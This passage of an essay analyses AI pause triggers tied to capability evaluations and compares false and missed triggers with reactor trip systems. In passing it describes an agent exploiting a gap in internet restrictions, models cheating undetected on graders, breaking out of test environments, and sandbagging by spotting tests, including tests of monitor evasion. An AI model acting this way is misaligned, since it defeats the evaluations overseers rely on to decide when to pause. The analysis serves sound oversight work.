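- A: exp(−0.9 ln 0.6 − 0.1 ln 0.4) = 1.74
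- B: exp(−0.8 ln 0.8 − 0.2 ln 0.2) = 1.65

B looks better although it makes twice as many mistakes, because its confidence matches its accuracy more closely.

According to Faisal, Kaplan would replace a single loss cap with three measures: a capability score taken after all training, direct tests of whether a model can evade safety monitors, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Auditors working inside the labs would verify the results. These measures would catch models like o3 that a loss cap misses, but each extra measure needs its own pipeline, which can also fail.

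### A score's path through the pipeline

The pipeline first has to load the right model. A lab may have one version fresh from pretraining, another after reinforcement learning and a third with safety filters, and the three can score very differently. Scores are usually lower if the model is tested too early, but a pipeline that tests only released products can miss the most capable model. For example, the lowest point on Anthropic's published loss curve comes from a system that the company uses internally and has not released.

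Testers then choose the prompts, tools and time limits. Mistakes here usually lower the score, because a model without the right tools may fail tasks it could otherwise solve. Suppose 30 of 100 tasks take more than an hour, and the testers leave an old one-hour limit in place. A model that could solve 90 of the tasks given enough time will score at most 70.

A mistake in the test environment can raise the score instead. Suppose a model has to break into a simulated company network, and a setup error gives it a password it was supposed to find itself. A gap in internet restrictions, like the one OpenAI's agent exploited during a training task, could have a similar effect if it let a model look up the answers. But a fault that raises the score does not always cause a false alarm, because a strong model might have got into the network without the password. The testers have to judge whether the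 model would have crossed the limit without the extra help.

Leaked test material also makes a model look more capable. If 3 percent of the text in a loss test was also in the training data, and the model memorized it and has zero loss on it, a true loss of 0.903 would be measured as 0.97 × 0.903 = 0.876 even though the model's ability hasn't changed. That drop is as large as the difference between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5.

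A lenient grader raises a model's score by accepting wrong answers, while a mistake in the answer key lowers the score of any model that gets that question right. Answer-key mistakes become a bigger problem as models become more capable than the people who write the answers. If 4 percent of the key is wrong, a model that answers every question correctly scores 96 percent and never sets off a trigger at 97 percent.

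Cheating raises the score if the grader checks only the final result. If a model can solve 40 percent of a test's tasks without cheating and cheats undetected on half of the rest, it will score 70 percent. The lab might still want to pause because of the cheating, but it would overestimate what the model can do.

The pipeline then has to combine the results. If a model scores 70 percent on nine tests and the tenth crashes, a program that records the crash as zero reports an average of 63 percent. The Epoch index avoids this by placing models and tests on a common scale of ability and difficulty. According to notes titled *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, it can estimate a model's score from any subset of the tests. The estimate is still uncertain. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives Google's Gemini 3 Pro a score of 153.99, with a range from 151.54 to 158.38. If a limit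 fell within that range, it would be unclear from the data whether the model had crossed it.

Finally, the program compares the score with the threshold. The threshold can be wrong, as it was in River Bend's turbine controls, or the two numbers can be in different units. A loss of 0.76 in natural logarithms is 1.10 in base-2 logarithms, or bits. A program written for natural logarithms but given bits would rate GPT-6.2 Astra as weaker than GPT-3.5. Even with the right units, Kaplan says the levels of Anthropic's and OpenAI's losses are not comparable, because each lab measures loss on its own data. The labs would need either a shared test set or separate thresholds.

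### How often would a false trigger happen?

Suppose a regulator requires ten tests every quarter, and each has a 2 percent chance of showing a crossing that has not happened. If the errors follow a bell curve, that is roughly the chance for a model whose true score is two standard errors below the limit. Ten tests a quarter give 40 results a year, so the chance of at least one false trigger in a year is

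1 − 0.98⁴⁰ = 0.55

An independent second pipeline could confirm each crossing before anyone acts. The probability that both are wrong on the same test is 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004, which lowers the chance of a false trigger in a year to 1.6 percent. But if a tenth of the faults affect both pipelines, shared faults alone cause a false crossing in 0.2 percent of tests, and the yearly chance is about 9 percent. This shared fraction corresponds to the beta factor in a reactor's voting system.

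Requiring confirmation also raises the chance of missing a real crossing. If two pipelines each independently miss 10 percent of real crossings, both detect a crossing only 81 percent of the time, so 19 percent are missed. The table compares four rules, and its last column assumes that the pipelines' misses are independent.

| Rule for acting | False trigger in a year, independent faults | False trigger in a year, a tenth of faults shared | Real crossing missed |
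|---|---|---|---|
| One pipeline | 55% | 55% | 10% |
| Both of two agree | 1.6% | 9% | 19% |
| Either of two | 80% | 78% | 1% |
| Two of three agree | 4.6% | 11% | 2.8% |

Requiring two out of three evaluation pipelines to agree before a pause makes both false pauses and missed ones less likely than relying on a single pipeline. Reactors use similar voting for this reason, though running three pipelines costs three times as much as running one. The benefit depends on how much the pipelines differ, because three copies of the same software with the same questions would behave much like one.

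A random miss may not last long, because the next quarter's test may detect the crossing. With one pipeline, the chance of missing it twice in a row is 1 percent. A persistent fault, such as a wrong answer key or an outdated time limit, will cause the same miss every quarter until somebody finds it.

A false trigger may also just start a pause early. A reactor at steady power stays near its normal water level, far from the setpoint, but AI capability scores have been rising steadily towards any limit set above them. The score rose 22 points between GPT-4o and o3, which OpenAI released about 11 months apart, or roughly 2 points a month. At that rate, a pause based on Gemini 3 Pro's published score would come about five weeks early if its true score were at the bottom of its range, and nine or ten weeks late if it were at the top. These estimates are rough because Epoch AI's index and Anthropic's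 version are not identical.

### What carries over from reactors

Amodei has compared AI pacing with a reactor, describing the waiting period as "a control rod that limits the speed of the AI automation loop" (quoted in Gould and Bostock, 2026, *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*). Parekh's article includes an animation of him lowering control rods into the loop. In both cases the rods slow a process that is running as intended, rather than dropping because an instrument is wrong. Nobody seems to have published a comparison between spurious reactor trips and false triggers of an AI pause.

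The comparison works well for shared faults. Two organizations may run separate pipelines that share questions, open-source test software or an AI model used as a grader. If that grader accepts a certain kind of wrong answer, both pipelines will overstate the score and appear to confirm each other, much as the four protection channels did at Palo Verde. A second pipeline therefore needs its own questions and grading method, even if that makes the two scores harder to compare.

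Missing data can also cause errors, often by making a model look safer than it is. A reactor channel that loses power normally signals for a shutdown, whereas an AI test that crashes may record a score of zero, the same score a harmless model would get. Treating every crash as a crossed danger threshold would be too strict, because with 40 tests a year and a 5 percent crash rate, it would cause about two needless pauses a year. AI developers usually have time to rerun a crashed test, so they can keep the model restricted until the test has run properly.

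When a test crashes, it is reasonable for an index to estimate the missing result from other tests if crashes are random. This is risky if the model caused the crash, for example by breaking out of the test environment, because the result would then be missing when it mattered most. A reactor fault that cuts off both the feedwater and the water measurement creates a similar problem.

An update that nobody notices could also change an evaluation pipeline's results. At Hatch, an engineer updated an office computer without knowing that the update could change data in a control system. Similarly, if a lab rents its grading model from another company, its scores could shift overnight when the vendor releases a new version. Change control helps only if somebody knows about the change. A simple extra defense is to keep an old model frozen and run it through the pipeline every quarter. Since the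 model stays the same, a rise in its score from 60 to 66 would mean the pipeline had changed.

A lab that pauses training still has to protect its model, which outsiders may try to steal, just as operators still have to cool a tripped reactor because it produces decay heat. Anthropic said it would use its six-week delay partly to protect its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A false trigger could be useful if the lab used the pause for repairs it needed anyway, though this would be a poor reason to tolerate bad tests.

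### Where the comparison breaks down

The biggest difference is how much time there is to check a measurement before acting on it. When a reactor at full power loses its feedwater, the protection system has to act within seconds, before anyone can repeat the measurement. At 2 points a month, AI capability would rise by about 0.2 points during a three-day recheck of a score, much less than the uncertainty in the score. AI developers therefore have less reason than reactor designers to accept false triggers for the sake of speed.

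This advantage is smaller if the model is already doing harm, as in the incidents before OpenAI's September pause. It also shrinks as progress speeds up. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer.

When a reactor's water-level reading is disputed, engineers can compare it with another gauge on the same vessel, since both should match the actual water level. AI capability has no agreed physical measure, so testers with a disputed score can only run more tests. They may find a bug that settles the matter, such as a mistake in the answer key. But if two well-made tests disagree, there may be no fact about the model's overall capability that proves one of them right.

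Limits for an AI pause are also harder to justify than reactor limits. A General Electric reactor trips on low water level when the water is still about 14 feet above the fuel, a margin engineers can work out from drawings. Nobody knows how many points on a capability index separate a safe model from one that could cause a catastrophe. If the limit is far too low, even a perfectly accurate pipeline will cause needless pauses.

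Finally, unlike the water level that a gauge measures, a model can pick up signs of a test and perform worse than it would in real use. More pipelines would not help much, since the model could underperform in all of them, and voting would then make the low score look more trustworthy. Kaplan proposes testing whether a model can evade its monitors, which addresses part of this problem, but a model could underperform in those tests as well.

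### The case for fearing missed triggers more

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes failures that the company's existing tests had missed. Staff saw them during limited internal use of a model for long tasks. The company paused access, built new tests from the failures and added monitoring. An outside regulator who saw only the original test results would have had no reason to act.

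More such misses are likely, since nobody can write a test for an ability they have not thought of. OpenAI's chart of losses has only a question mark between 0.68 and 0.70, just below its best internal model at 0.73. 新智元 quotes Pachocki as saying that he does not know what the capabilities in that range will be and that OpenAI may not be testing for them today. He also wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to "continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*.

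Simple triggers can also go out of date. California's SB 53, a 2025 AI transparency law, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Faisal reports that most Claude models released in 2026 were trained with fewer, including some that advanced the frontier. A pause trigger based on the same number would have missed them even if the lab had counted the operations accurately.

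The harm from a false trigger looks modest by comparison. Using a model of AI progress from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, Gould and Bostock estimate that a 14-day wait after every new frontier model would delay superintelligence by 37 days in total, and a 60-day wait would delay it by 126 days. The delays are small because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. These estimates are for a wait after every model, so one false trigger should cause a shorter delay.

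Some critics think even the intended pauses are much too short. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving near the Grand Canyon in thick fog, and says the driver needs to stop the car. He assumes for the sake of argument that there are six more generations of Claude between the start of self-improvement and a critical level of capability. If Anthropic waited 14 days for each generation, the waits would add only 12 weeks in total.

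False triggers still do harm. Amodei expects AI to help cure diseases and fears that authoritarian states will build it first if democracies stop. OpenAI said its September pause made it lose ground to competitors, and that it often has to make safety decisions without knowing whether other labs follow the same standards. A lab that paused by mistake would lose ground in the same way. Repeated false triggers could also lead a lab to miss a real danger, because managers who have paused twice for nothing may raise the limit or explain away the third warning. Reactor owners cannot legally switch off a protection system because it causes false shutdowns, but Anthropic describes its voluntary steps as experiments, not permanent commitments.

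Suppose that, in the earlier example, a real crossing happens on average once every five years. Requiring two pipelines to agree would then prevent about 0.78 false triggers a year and add about 0.018 missed crossings, so it is worth doing only if a missed crossing is less than about 44 times as bad as a false trigger. If a false trigger delays work by a few weeks and a missed crossing could mean losing control of an AI system, the ratio is probably well above 44, and a single pipeline would be better.

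A lab could do better still by stopping its use of a model for research as soon as one pipeline shows a crossing, then lifting the restriction after a week if neither of two other pipelines confirms it. With the same error rates, the lab would lose about six days a year to false alarms. The recheck would wrongly confirm a false alarm about once in 30 years if faults were independent, or once in nine or ten years if a tenth of them were shared. The lab would miss about 11 percent of real crossings, compared with 10 percent for a single pipeline.
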